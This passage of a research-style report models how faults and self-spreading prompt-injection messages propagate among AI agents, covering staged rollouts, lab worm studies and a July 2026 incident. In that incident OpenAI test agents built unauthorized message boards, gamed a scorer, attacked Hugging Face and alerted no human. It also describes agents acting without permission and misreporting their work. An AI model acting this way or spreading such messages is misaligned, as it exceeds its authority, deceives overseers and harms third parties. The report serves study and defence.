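A developer can limit the damage from a faulty update by giving it to a few copies first. Suppose the developer runs 10,000 copies and sends a new prompt to 1 percent of them immediately, to 10 percent after 6 hours and to all of them after 24 hours. If somebody notices a fault after 4 hours and stops the rollout, the prompt will have reached 100 copies instead of all 10,000.

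The next table also gives the total time that copies spend running the faulty prompt, assuming that the rollback is instant.

| Fault noticed after | Copies reached, staged | Copy-hours, staged | Copy-hours, immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 100 | 400 | 40,000 |
| 12 hours | 1,000 | 6,600 | 120,000 |
| 30 hours | 10,000 | 78,600 | 300,000 |

A small first stage would probably have caught CrowdStrike's fault, because the machines crashed soon after receiving the file. The company has since added stages for updates of this type, with a waiting period after each. If xAI's staff had noticed Grok's replies as quickly as they did, but under this schedule, the change would have been at the 10 percent stage. But a 24-hour schedule would have been too short to catch GPT-4o's fault or any of the Claude faults.

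Rare faults are especially hard to catch when only 1 percent of copies have the update. Suppose each copy completes ten tasks an hour and the new prompt causes a serious error in one task out of 100,000. The 100 copies in the first stage complete 6,000 tasks in six hours, so the error has only a 6 percent chance of occurring. By the end of the 10 percent stage, the chance has risen to 84 percent, but one strange result among 186,000 tasks is easy to dismiss. After the full release, the error occurs about once an hour. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing the error in the first stage, the developer would have to keep that stage running for twelve and a half days.

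Once people recognize a fault, a staged release reduces the number of further errors while staff investigate and decide what to do. If people recognize the fault only after it has happened ten times, a staged release does not prevent those ten errors.

Anthropic's routing fault happened to resemble a gradual rollout with a long first stage. For 24 days it affected less than 1 percent of Sonnet 4 requests, and the company still had not identified it when that percentage began to rise. Anthropic normally tries changes on small groups first, but its evaluations missed the drop in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

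Users in a small trial may also like the fault. OpenAI had tried the new GPT-4o on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company trusted the positive results, and none of its release checks tested for excessive agreeableness. A larger trial would not have helped, because the trial measured approval, which the faulty model was good at winning.

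Faults that spread between copies could also pass the early stages because the updated copies may mostly message copies that are not susceptible. Suppose an update makes copies susceptible to a bad instruction, and R0 would be 5 if every copy had the update. If the updated copies are scattered at random, R0 is only 0.05 at the 1 percent stage and 0.5 at the 10 percent stage. At 10 percent, each initial case leads to an average of two cases in total, counting itself. Once more than 20 percent of the copies have the update, R0 exceeds 1 and the infection can spread widely. A developer could make such a fault easier to detect by updating whole teams of agents that work together, so that the updated copies mostly contact each other.

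Testing a model before release can catch faults before they reach any users. In September 2026, OpenAI canceled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal report that the model was not always honest about what it had done and would push ahead with tasks without asking permission. Both faults would be serious in a widely deployed agent, and OpenAI found them before the public had the model.

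Internal testing misses more faults when it differs from real use. The Claude Code bug that deleted reasoning got through code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic now plans to have more employees use the exact version customers get, and to add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that could make the agent less capable.

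Releasing updates in stages also delays the good ones. If an infection among 10,000 agents doubled every hour, it would grow 64-fold in 6 hours. On the schedule above, a prompt that blocked it would have reached only 10 percent of the copies by then. Releasing the prompt to every copy at once would be faster, but a mistake in it could disable the whole fleet. Running some of the work on a different model would limit that risk, provided the two models don't fail in the same way.

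### What a rollback can undo

On December 14, 2025, a routing mistake at Anthropic kept many requests from reaching Claude for 78 minutes, as long as CrowdStrike's faulty file was live. According to Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025), service was back to normal as soon as the company reversed the change. CrowdStrike's customers needed days to recover because the damage was on their own machines, many of which could no longer receive a correction. Anthropic could fix its fault faster because it controlled the affected systems.

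A bad update to a hosted agent can spread faster than any recorded worm and still be much easier to reverse. Slammer had to find each machine to infect, and Conficker's cleanup went on for years. A developer that runs every copy could send them all a bad prompt within seconds and replace it just as quickly.

That advantage shrinks when other companies host or install the software. Anthropic had a fix for its 2025 routing fault on September 4, but didn't finish installing it on its own platforms and Google's cloud service until September 16, when installation on Amazon's service was still unfinished. The fix for the deleted reasoning came in a new version of Claude Code, so anyone who didn't update presumably still had the bug.

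A rollback also does not undo what the agents did while they were faulty. If an agent skipped identity checks on refunds for 78 minutes, restoring its old prompt would stop further mistakes but not recover the money already refunded.

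## Laboratory outbreaks of infectious messages between agents

Text can carry a fault from one copy of an agent to another, whereas a faulty update reaches copies only from the developer. An AI model receives its operator's instructions, a stranger's email and another agent's message all as text, and can't reliably tell which to obey. If an agent follows a message's instructions to take some action and pass the message on, the next agent to read its output may do the same, so the behavior can spread without any program moving between machines.

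Any of these steps can fail. The agent may ignore the message, forget it before its next conversation, or garble it when passing it on. Since 2024, researchers have measured how often the steps succeed in closed test systems. Their experiments began with material designed to spread, though Wu and colleagues found that agents often continue another agent's unsafe work even when it wasn't designed to spread. Outside this research, OpenAI reported that self-copying messages emerged while it was training its own models to resist attacks, with no effect beyond simulated tools, according to *Share-Borne AI Virus*.

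### Email assistants, simulated towns and an infectious image

In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, a worm that spread between email assistants and was named after an internet worm of 1988. The assistants automatically saved incoming messages and consulted them when writing new ones, so an infectious email could end up in an outgoing message without anyone clicking anything. The researchers tested the worm on 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one setup, about one in five generated messages infected a new assistant, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). At that rate, an outbreak could grow only if each infected assistant sent more than five generated messages before somebody cleaned it.

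In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents that talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The number of infected agents followed an S-shaped curve, and the infection reached everyone after 4.7 rounds in the town of 10 and about 10.7 in the town of 50. Lee and Tiwari concluded that infections spread more efficiently in larger groups. But the logistic equation already predicts that a town five times as large needs only about 1.8 times as long, and the larger town was slower than that, taking 2.3 times as long.

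Agents in these towns recalled only three memories at a time. When the infectious message was not among them, the infection soon disappeared, so forgetting had the same effect as cleaning. In separate tests on small teams of agents, attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the older GPT-3.5. When attacks failed, GPT-4o had usually ignored the message, while GPT-3.5 had more often made mistakes in carrying it out.

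In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) used an image instead of text. They altered it so that agents that viewed it would produce a harmful output the researchers had chosen. In every round, the agents formed random pairs. One agent in each pair picked a picture from its album and asked the other about it, and the other saved a copy.

Let i_t be the share of agents that carry the infectious picture after t rounds, q the chance that a carrier infects its partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the picture in a given round. (Gu and colleagues write β for q.) Only half of the agents ask questions, so

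i_(t+1) = (1 − γ)i_t + (q/2)i_t(1 − i_t).

This is a discrete-time SIS model with an infection rate of q/2 per round. The infection dies out if q/2 is no larger than γ. Otherwise, the infected share of agents settles at 1 − 2γ/q.

Agents lost the infectious picture when their albums filled up and they deleted the oldest pictures. The infection took about 23 rounds to reach 90 percent of 256 agents when albums held two pictures, compared with 17 or 18 rounds when they held ten.

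In the largest simulation, the infection reached nearly all of one million agents in 27 to 31 rounds. According to the paper's introduction, this run started from a single agent, but according to the section on the experiment, the researchers gave the picture to 1,024 agents to save computing time. The number of carriers can grow by at most half in each round, so getting from 1 agent to 1,024 would have taken at least 17 more rounds. Even with those rounds added, the spread would be quick for a population of a million. By the same equation, a billion agents would need only 14 to 17 rounds more than a million.

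Gu and colleagues also tried infectious text for comparison, and it infected nobody.

### AgentWorm's 2,250 trials

By March 2026, text worked well as an infectious message. In *AgentWorm*, researchers at Peking University and elsewhere tested such a message on OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents with more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent keeps files of standing instructions and reads them at the start of every session. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the message among these instructions, acted on it after a restart and passed it on.

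The experiments covered five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks, with 50 trials of each combination. An infected agent could make up to three attempts in each trial. Overall, 63 percent of trials succeeded.

| Model | Success on first attempt | Success within three attempts | Agents that passed the message on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 62% | 84% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 78% | 89% |
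| GLM-5 | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 46% | 56% | 64% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 22% | 40% | 55% |

More agents passed the message on than met all three conditions. Some agents, particularly those running on Kimi-K2.5, saved the message and spread it but refused to carry out the harmful task. An operator who looked only for harmful actions would miss these agents.

Repeated attempts helped less than they would have if their outcomes were independent. With a 48 percent chance per attempt, three independent attempts against GLM-5 would succeed 86 percent of the time, but the observed figure was 56 percent. One reason is that resistance depended on the route. GLM-5 accepted the message in 90 percent of trials when it came in an add-on from a public marketplace, but in only 39 percent when it came from a web page or directly from another agent. Across all models, the success rates were 82 percent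 for add-ons, 55 percent for direct messages and 51 percent for web pages. An outbreak model with a single adoption probability would therefore overstate how much repeated attempts help against agents that resist a particular route.

### What happens to the message after several hops

The researchers also let the message travel from agent to agent for up to five hops in 90 chains. They used Minimax-M2.5, the easiest model to infect. Chains averaged 4.8 hops when the message spread through add-ons, 4.1 through web pages and 3.0 through direct messages.

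An agent that recommends an add-on or a web page points the next agent to a fixed copy, so the content stays the same. In a direct message, the model has to write the text out again and loses some of the meaning. An order from a coordinator became a suggestion from a peer, and the instructions grew vaguer. Each further hop succeeded 74 percent of the time.

At that rate, a chain would have only a 5 percent chance of surviving ten hops. But an outbreak can branch. If each infected agent contacts two others, it infects about 1.5 of them on average, so the outbreak can grow even though most individual chains end.

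A message can lose its original meaning and remain just as infectious. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) followed beliefs and goals through chains of up to ten hops. The researchers erased each agent's conversation between meetings, so only its saved files remained. In some chains, the message kept spreading at about the same rate while its content changed. One message about the rights of AI systems eventually lost its position on rights and kept only the idea of a chain of minds that recognize one another. Harmful messages generally spread less well than harmless ones, and the researchers judged the risk "real but currently limited".

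### Persistence and transfer between frameworks

In 90 trials with five restarts each, the message was still among the OpenClaw agent's instructions every time. Resetting a session doesn't cure the agent even temporarily, because the new session reads the same file. In the equations, the recovery rate γ is zero until a person or a separate program cleans the file.

Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, found the same kind of persistence in three open-source frameworks, which they left unnamed while the developers worked on fixes. In each framework, agents saved the infectious text, read it later and sent it to others, with no human action after the first message. The infection persisted but did not spread when Zha and Wang blocked the agents from sending messages, and it could still spread but did not persist when they instead blocked the agents from writing files.

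The message traveled three hops within each framework and three hops along a chain that crossed from one framework to another. Zha and Wang did not have to adapt it for the crossing. It also passed from agents with few permissions to agents that could run programs, which then carried out the attacker's instructions. A company that gives its outward-facing agents few permissions could therefore still be at risk if agents with more permissions trust their messages.

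The AgentWorm researchers had to redesign their attack for a second framework, Hermes Agent. It succeeded there in 57 percent of 60 trials, compared with 91 percent for the add-on route in OpenClaw with the same model. The gap may be due to differences in how the frameworks check and load saved text. Zha and Wang report that both models they tested, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, complied every time, but they don't give the number of trials. Their work is therefore better evidence that transfer is possible than of how often it happens.

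### A projection for 40,000 agents

The AgentWorm researchers used their success rates to project an outbreak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents. They assumed that each infected agent contacts k = 5 others per interaction cycle and that each contact succeeds at the measured attack success rate (ASR). They also assumed that people clean a fraction γ of the infected agents per cycle and that cleaned agents can be reinfected, as in the SIS model.

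At the start, when nearly every agent is clean, one infected agent turns into 1 + k·ASR infected agents within a cycle. Cleaning leaves a fraction 1 − γ of them, so the number infected is multiplied in each cycle by

(1 + k·ASR)(1 − γ).

The outbreak shrinks if this factor is below 1. Solving for γ gives the cleaning rate above which the infection dies out:

γ = k·ASR/(1 + k·ASR).

With Kimi-K2.5, k·ASR is 5 × 0.40 = 2, so one infected agent becomes three on average, and people have to clean more than two of the three to shrink the outbreak. With Minimax-M2.5, one becomes 5.2, and people have to clean more than 4.2 of them, or about 81 percent.

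If cleaning is slower than that, the infection settles at a steady level. The researchers converted the growth and cleaning per cycle into continuous rates, ln(1 + k·ASR) and −ln(1 − γ). The SIS formula then gives the long-run infected share as

i* = 1 + ln(1 − γ)/ln(1 + k·ASR).

| Model | Infected in the long run, 5% cleaned per cycle | Infected in the long run, 50% cleaned per cycle | Cleaning needed for extinction, per cycle |
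|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 97% | 58% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 56% | 80% |
| GLM-5 and Nemotron-3-Super | 96% | 48% | 74% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 95% | 37% | 67% |

Differences between models have little effect on long-run infection when cleaning is rare. Kimi-K2.5 resisted more than twice as many attacks as DeepSeek-V3.2 did, yet its long-run infected share is only two percentage points lower at 5 percent cleaning. At 50 percent cleaning, the gap is 19 points.

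According to the paper's formula, cleaning infected agents at a high enough rate would prevent a large outbreak. The paper concludes that frequent cleaning alone can't do this, which holds for the two cleaning rates it tried with five contacts per cycle. Reducing contacts to one per cycle, at the average success rate of 63 percent, would lower the threshold cleaning rate to 39 percent. In the paper's curves for that case, the infection dies out when people clean half of the infected agents per cycle.

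The threshold also depends on when the cleaning happens. The calculation assumes that people can clean agents infected during the same cycle. If they can clean only agents that were already infected when the cycle began, as in the Agent Smith equation, the multiplication factor is 1 − γ + k·ASR. With Kimi-K2.5, each of those agents infects two others before people clean it. The factor is therefore at least 2, and no cleaning rate would be enough to stop the spread.

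### How far to trust the projection

The paper labels k·ASR as "R0" on its curves, with values from 2.0 to 4.2. These values are infections per cycle, not over an agent's whole infectious life, so they don't change when people clean faster. The paper separately gives the usual reproduction number, which is 21 to 32 when people clean 5 percent per cycle. At 50 percent, it would be 1.6 to 2.4.

A cycle also has no fixed length. With 5 percent cleaning, the number of infected Minimax-M2.5 agents doubles every 0.43 cycles. This takes 26 minutes if a cycle lasts an hour, close to Code Red's doubling time, and more than 10 hours if a cycle lasts a day. The time available for cleaning also scales with the length of a cycle. With one-hour cycles, people would have to clean infected agents within 36 to 55 minutes on average to end the outbreak, depending on the model.

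Zha and Wang's work suggests that the length of a cycle could depend on how often agents wake up to check for work. The agents they studied did so at scheduled intervals, and an infected agent passed the message on at its next wake-up. Zha and Wang think an infection could reach every connected agent within minutes if the intervals are short, but they published no measured times. An operator could slow this kind of infection by lengthening the interval, without anyone having to detect it.

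The projection also assumes that any agent can reach any other. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tested a more restricted arrangement, in which each assistant worked for a different person and could infect others only through documents that their users exchanged. The researchers ran each of four models in three simulated groups of 30 assistants, starting with three infected documents per group. The message eventually reached 60 to 100 percent of the assistants.

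The infection spread at a roughly steady pace of about one new case every two time steps, rather than exponentially. In a related set of smaller simulations, a clean assistant that read an infected document adopted the message 69 to 100 percent of the time, depending on the model, but only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected. In the larger groups, each early case infected 1.3 to 2.1 other assistants, far below the 21 to 32 in the AgentWorm projection, although an assistant in a group of 30 could never have infected that many.

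Among infected assistants, the most active 20 percent caused 69 percent of the infections, and 53 percent infected nobody. Roughly 42 percent would have infected nobody even if chance alone had decided who infected whom, because in a group this small each infected assistant can infect fewer than one other on average.

One document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections in its run. Like the basic SIS model, the AgentWorm projection leaves out infectious material that survives outside the agents, so it may underestimate how much cleaning is necessary. (The document experiments relied on an outside server run by the attacker, so blocking unapproved connections would have stopped that version of the attack.)

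The projection also assumes that all 40,000 agents run on the same model. If the chance of infection depends only on the receiving agent, a random mix of models behaves at first like a population with the average success rate. With half the agents on Minimax-M2.5 and half on Kimi-K2.5, the average is 62 percent and the cleaning threshold is 76 percent. Mixing models would therefore help only to the extent that the added models are more resistant. An attacker may also prepare for several models. When Gu and colleagues designed their picture to work on two models, it infected nearly every agent in a population split evenly between them.

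The success rates may be too high because, as the AgentWorm paper points out, real channels carry other messages, and people may notice a suspicious request and step in. They may also be too low because the projection leaves out agents that spread the message without carrying out the harmful task. Counting every agent that passed the message on raises the cleaning threshold for Kimi-K2.5 from 67 to 73 percent.

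More recent models may be harder to infect. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that it took 4,002 test runs to develop a message that spread reliably among agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers gave up on Grok 4.6 after 571 runs because of the cost. Luna had looked about as resistant at a similar stage of the search, so their failure to find such a message for Grok is only weak evidence that it is immune.

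### Isolation worked, but nobody had switched it on

OpenClaw can run an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed environment that discards its files when the session ends. With this setting on, none of the AgentWorm attacks succeeded, because the message never reached the agent's permanent instructions. The probability that an agent would adopt the message was effectively zero, so the infection could not spread however often agents contacted each other.

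Restricting which commands the agents could run was much less effective at stopping the spread. It blocked every harmful task, but 75 percent of agents still saved the message and 70 percent passed it on, compared with 79 and 76 percent without the restriction. The restriction looks perfect by the paper's measure of overall success, which counted an attack as successful only if the agent also carried out the task.

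Written warnings had mixed results. The strongest warning that the AgentWorm researchers found among OpenClaw's users lowered the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 percent. If each infected agent contacted five others per cycle, people would still have to clean about 65 percent of infected agents per cycle to stop the spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that a brief warning about self-spreading ideas made agents almost immune. The AgentWorm agents often read the warning and the infectious instructions in the same trusted file and gave them equal weight, which may explain part of the difference. The two research teams also used different models and messages.

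Zha and Wang tried a defense that doesn't depend on the model's judgment. A separate program tracks text that came from outside and prevents an agent from rereading it while the agent can still take risky actions. It blocked every attack they had demonstrated in the one framework where they tested it. They also proved that the method prevents this kind of spread, assuming the program catches every relevant read and every risky action.

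To find out how many people used the sandbox, the AgentWorm researchers examined OpenClaw settings that users had published on GitHub. None of the 36 backups of personal installations had it switched on, and neither did any of the 14 active deployments. People who publish their settings may not be typical, and even a result of 0 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10 percent. Users may leave the sandbox off partly for convenience, since it also discards useful changes that an agent makes to its own files, and defenses against infectious messages can make it harder for agents to work together. Of the 36 personal installations, 29 required a login, which controls who can connect to the agent but doesn't protect it from infectious messages it reads after somebody has logged in.

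## The July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents joined forces

Researchers wrote the infectious messages in the laboratory outbreaks, but in July 2026 unsafe behavior spread among OpenAI's agents without anyone designing it to. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills, and each was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a place where they could leave messages for one another, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

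The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two researchers at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They estimate that about 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI says in its technical report that it had trained the research model to be highly persistent.

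In each task of the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. Some of these tasks are unintentionally impossible. Agents stuck on them began looking for ways to cheat, and some searched an internal service that supplied all the agents with software packages. There they noticed traces of other agents and started leaving messages.

### How quickly agents joined

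At about 23:00 UTC on July 8, one agent posted the first message on what became the main board, asking for help with an impossible task. The board had posts from 53 agents after three hours and from 76 after six. By the end of July 13, about 1,200 agents had taken part, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

| Period | Participants so far | Doubling time, if growth was exponential |
|---|---|---|
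| First 3 hours | 1 to 53 | 31 minutes |
| Next 3 hours | 53 to 76 | 5.8 hours |
| Next 115 hours | 76 to about 1,200 | 29 hours |

Wijk and colleagues write in their summary that over 50 agents had joined "within a few hours". If that meant two to four hours, the number doubled every 21 to 43 minutes. Their exact count for the third hour gives a doubling time of 31 minutes, not much slower than Code Red's.

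This estimate is rough because it assumes that one agent started the outbreak and that each newcomer helped recruit the next. If five agents had been about to find the board on their own, the same count would give a doubling time of 53 minutes. Growth also slowed much too early for an outbreak of this kind. If the number of participants had kept doubling every 31 minutes, it would have gone from 53 to 76 in about a quarter of an hour and reached 1,200 within five and a half hours of the first message.

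Much of the later growth followed OpenAI's launch schedule. The company launched more sets of agents on July 10 and 11, and many of those agents also found the board. The joining curve therefore depends on both when agents started running and how readily they joined.

### A shared board as a contaminated well

In the SI model, twice as many infected copies cause twice as many new infections. But one agent's posts on a message board can recruit readers even if no other agent has ever posted there. Similarly, the rate at which a contaminated well makes people ill depends on how often they drink from it, not on how many are already ill.

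Let N be the number of running agents that would join if they read the board often enough, and n the number that have joined. If each agent looks at the board a times per hour and joins with probability q each time, then

dn/dt = aq(N − n), with the solution n = N(1 − e^(−aqt)).

This equation describes infection from a shared source. It has the same form as the one for a faulty update, so growth is fastest at the start and has no doubling time. Each new launch of agents raises N and sets off another burst of joining, which tapers off.

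The counts at three and six hours fit this equation if N is about 94 and aq is about 0.28 per hour. Each agent that had not yet joined would then have had a 24 percent chance of joining in the next hour. But the same counts also fit a logistic curve that starts with one agent, initially doubles about every 24 minutes and levels off at 76. Two counts aren't enough to distinguish the curves, because each curve has two adjustable numbers. The count after one hour would help, because the shared-source curve gives 23 participants and the logistic curve only 5.

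The process was probably a mixture. An empty board attracts nobody, and a busy one is easier to notice and more useful to join. But participants posted 1,188 messages in the first three hours, so after that, newcomers had plenty to read whether or not anyone else joined.

Removing participants one at a time does little to stop recruitment through a shared source. If OpenAI had shut down each participant at a rate of 0.5 per hour and replaced it with a fresh agent, then with aq at 0.28, about 36 percent of the agents inclined to join would still have been on the board at any moment. Blocking access to the board would have reduced a to zero and ended recruitment.

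### From the board to the attack

In the board's early hours, most messages were about finding valid solutions to the tasks, but by July 10 most were about how to cheat. Agents had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, although OpenAI's version of the test did not check this. Many could already produce the right answer by cheating, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer.

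Some agents hoped to find information about the scorer on Hugging Face. Early on July 11 one of them gained access to private data there, and another repeated the method and posted it on the board. Wijk and colleagues tracked 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. The share of these agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent, so at least 370 of them changed what they were doing. The rest of the roughly 700 attackers had arrived more recently and joined very quickly once they found the board.

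This 90 percent isn't an estimate of q for agents in general, because these agents had already chosen to use an unauthorized board, and Wijk and colleagues counted even those that took part only briefly. An agent with a solvable task might have reacted quite differently to the same post.

Wijk and colleagues also had AI agents classify the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives:

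- 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it.
- 89 were looking for a solution to their task or for records of other agents' attempts.
- 25 were following an assignment from another agent or dividing up work.
- 21 wanted to help other agents.

The researchers did not have time to check these classifications in detail, but the results suggest that most agents joined for a reason they already had and learned a way to act on it from the board.

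Many agents recognized in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused over the same concern. When another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as authorization and went ahead. Other agents read the board, judged the activity unethical and left.

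None of the agents told a human. Wijk and colleagues searched all the agents' transcripts and found only three to six that considered it. This should worry an operator who expects uninfected copies to report infected ones, since the agents that declined to take part did not raise an alarm either.

### Why activity fell

At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, about 21 hours after the first successful access to Hugging Face's data, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running at the same time. The attack's eleven most important coordinators had all stopped by early that day. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that an outside process ended the runs, because two batches that started at different times were cut off together and no agent had mentioned a shared deadline.

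Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13, after activity had already dropped considerably. OpenAI did not notice suspicious activity until July 19, or connect it to the Hugging Face attack until July 20. It then stopped the tests and disabled the parts of the service that agents had used as a board. The main decline therefore came before either company's containment measures, though someone at OpenAI may have ended the runs for an unrelated reason.

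When runs end, the removal rate γ in the equations rises, just as it would if a defender shut down infected agents. A defender can also block the source or make new agents less susceptible, but the end of these runs did neither. After July 13, another set of agents found the board and adopted some of its conventions. On July 19, agents running on a different model recovered material that earlier agents had left on the service and used it to regain administrator access.

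OpenAI had already erased one of the agents' message boards by accident, when it rebuilt the service after an outage in early July. Agents had been leaving each other messages there since May. OpenAI resumed the tests on July 7, and the earliest runs in Wijk and colleagues' data began at about 21:00 UTC that evening. Within 20 hours, by 17:00 the next day, some agents were exchanging messages on a new board.

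Erasing the messages had removed the source but left the agents as susceptible as before. According to OpenAI's technical report, the research model was in training while the earlier board existed. OpenAI believes that the habit of using such boards grew out of training agents to work in teams, and its monitoring found that unauthorized communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the model. If an operator had cleared the board again without changing the model or closing the service, another board would probably have appeared.

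### Limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. They agreed with the company on seven questions and a period from June 26 to July 13. This left out the earlier message boards in training and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report. They write that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report says so.

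The amount of material was also a problem. The final data included about 1.2 million entries from the board and 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text). The researchers had agents do most of the reading. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and the researchers can't rule out that the agents misled them.

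The first transcripts OpenAI provided covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity, but later ones brought the share to a little over 90 percent. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the researchers estimated them from moments when an agent had looked up the time. In a test, the median error was about 12 seconds, but some estimates may be off by hours. The broad sequence of events on July 11 is therefore probably reliable, but the exact order in which two agents changed course may not be.

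### The Tencent model

Two months after the incident, Wu and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab proposed that such failures develop like an epidemic. In their model, an agent first deviates by itself during ordinary work, which they call an accidental mutation. Other agents that receive its unsafe plan but have not yet acted on it are "exposed". Some agents that adopt the plan later recover, because they correct themselves or an operator stops or resets them, but recovery brings no lasting immunity.

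If each decision has a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a deviation, or seed, then 100,000 decisions have a 63 percent chance of producing at least one, by the earlier formula for a first case, 1 − (1 − p)^m. An agent this reliable would look safe in almost any test, but a large deployment could still produce a seed within hours.

What happens next depends on R0 = dq, where d is the average number of handoffs an infected agent makes before recovering and q is the adoption probability, as before. With two handoffs and a 40 percent chance of adoption, R0 is 0.8. The first agent infects 0.8 others on average, these infect 0.64, and so on. The mean size of the whole cascade, including the first agent, is

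1 + R0 + R0² + … = 1/(1 − R0) = 5.

The formula holds only when R0 is below 1. When several types of model work together, the mean cascade size is the sum of the entries of (I − K)^(−1)v, where I is the identity matrix, K is the table of infections between types described earlier, and v is the vector of initial cases by type.

Close to the threshold, a small increase in the adoption probability q makes the average cascade much larger. With two handoffs, raising q from 40 to 45 percent doubles the mean cascade from 5 to 10 agents, and at 49 percent the mean is 50. In the example, 100,000 decisions produce one seed on average, and therefore five infected agents. An operator could reduce this to 2.5 agents by halving the rate of spontaneous deviations, or to 1.7 by halving the adoption probability.

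R0 = dq is difficult to apply to the July incident. Hundreds of agents may read the same post on a board long after its author has stopped running, so the author doesn't pass its work to a fixed number of others. To estimate R0, investigators would have to decide which of the many messages an agent had read caused it to join.

### How often agents continue unsafe work

Wu and colleagues tested the adoption step with RogueHandoff-20, a set of 20 simulated tasks that includes handling a customer refund, processing medical data and shutting down a model. In each task the agent has two tools for inspecting the situation, a third that causes harm and a fourth that resolves the problem safely.

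Every model attempted each task in three versions. It received a legitimate request in the normal version and a harmful one in the direct version. In the inherited version, its history already contained a harmful request and partly completed work, ending just before the harmful action, and its only new instruction was "Continue". The researchers had produced this history with a modified Qwen model that rarely refused requests. They counted harm only if the agent under test then carried out the action.

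| Model | Harm, normal task | Harm, direct request | Harm, inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

Harm occurred in 0 to 5 percent of normal tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of tasks with inherited unsafe work. If q equaled the rates for inherited unsafe work, R0 would exceed 1 once an infected agent handed its work to more than 2.5 others for GLM-5.3-Flash, or just over one for Qwen. But the test didn't measure whether the agents would pass the unsafe work on, so these thresholds are only illustrative.

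The comparison with direct requests is less conclusive. Inheriting the work increased harm for all four models, but each percentage comes from only 20 tasks, run once. The increase is unlikely to be due to chance for DeepSeek and GLM-5.3. For Qwen, it reflects only two tasks that became harmful and one that became harmless. The normal tasks also can't rule out rare deviations, because a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 14 percent.

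A follow-up experiment suggests that the unfinished action matters more than the amount of unsafe text. DeepSeek caused harm 85 percent of the time when it inherited the complete output, but never when Wu and colleagues cut that output off after about a quarter, half or three-quarters. It didn't recover in the shortened versions either, and timed out or left the task unresolved every time. GLM-5.3-Flash caused harm in 6 of the 22 shortened versions that ended with a complete action and in none of the 38 that broke off in ordinary text or reasoning.

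The adoption rates from RogueHandoff-20 may not apply to the July incident, because those agents mostly read messages from strangers on a board and did not find a harmful action in their own history. The test does support the more general point that a model that rarely starts unsafe work may still continue it, which also fits the incident.

### Contagion or a common cause?

The two main alternatives to contagion, common inputs and independent discovery, both clearly played a part in July.

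Shared inputs explain much about which agents joined. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and OpenAI reports that 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board were among these. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as any other task. Most of the agents also ran on the same model, all of them used the same software service, and many had drawn the same mistaken conclusion about the scorer.

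Some agents also came up with the same ideas independently. The agent that founded the main board didn't know that others had been exchanging messages elsewhere on the service for about five hours. Two agents later invented personal mailboxes separately, about five hours apart. Wu and colleagues also cite a report of about 18,000 posts on a public wiki by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems.

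Seeds were evidently not rare in this population. If the expected rate were only 0.1 independent boards a day, two or more would appear on fewer than 1 percent of days. The epidemic account is most useful where unsafe plans spread easily but seldom arise, whereas in July they also arose easily.

Common inputs and independent discovery don't explain the events of July 11 nearly as well. The 533 agents had been on the board for hours or days, with the same tasks and access, and about four-fifths of them had not yet joined the attack. Hundreds then joined within hours of another agent's post. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain by the tasks alone.

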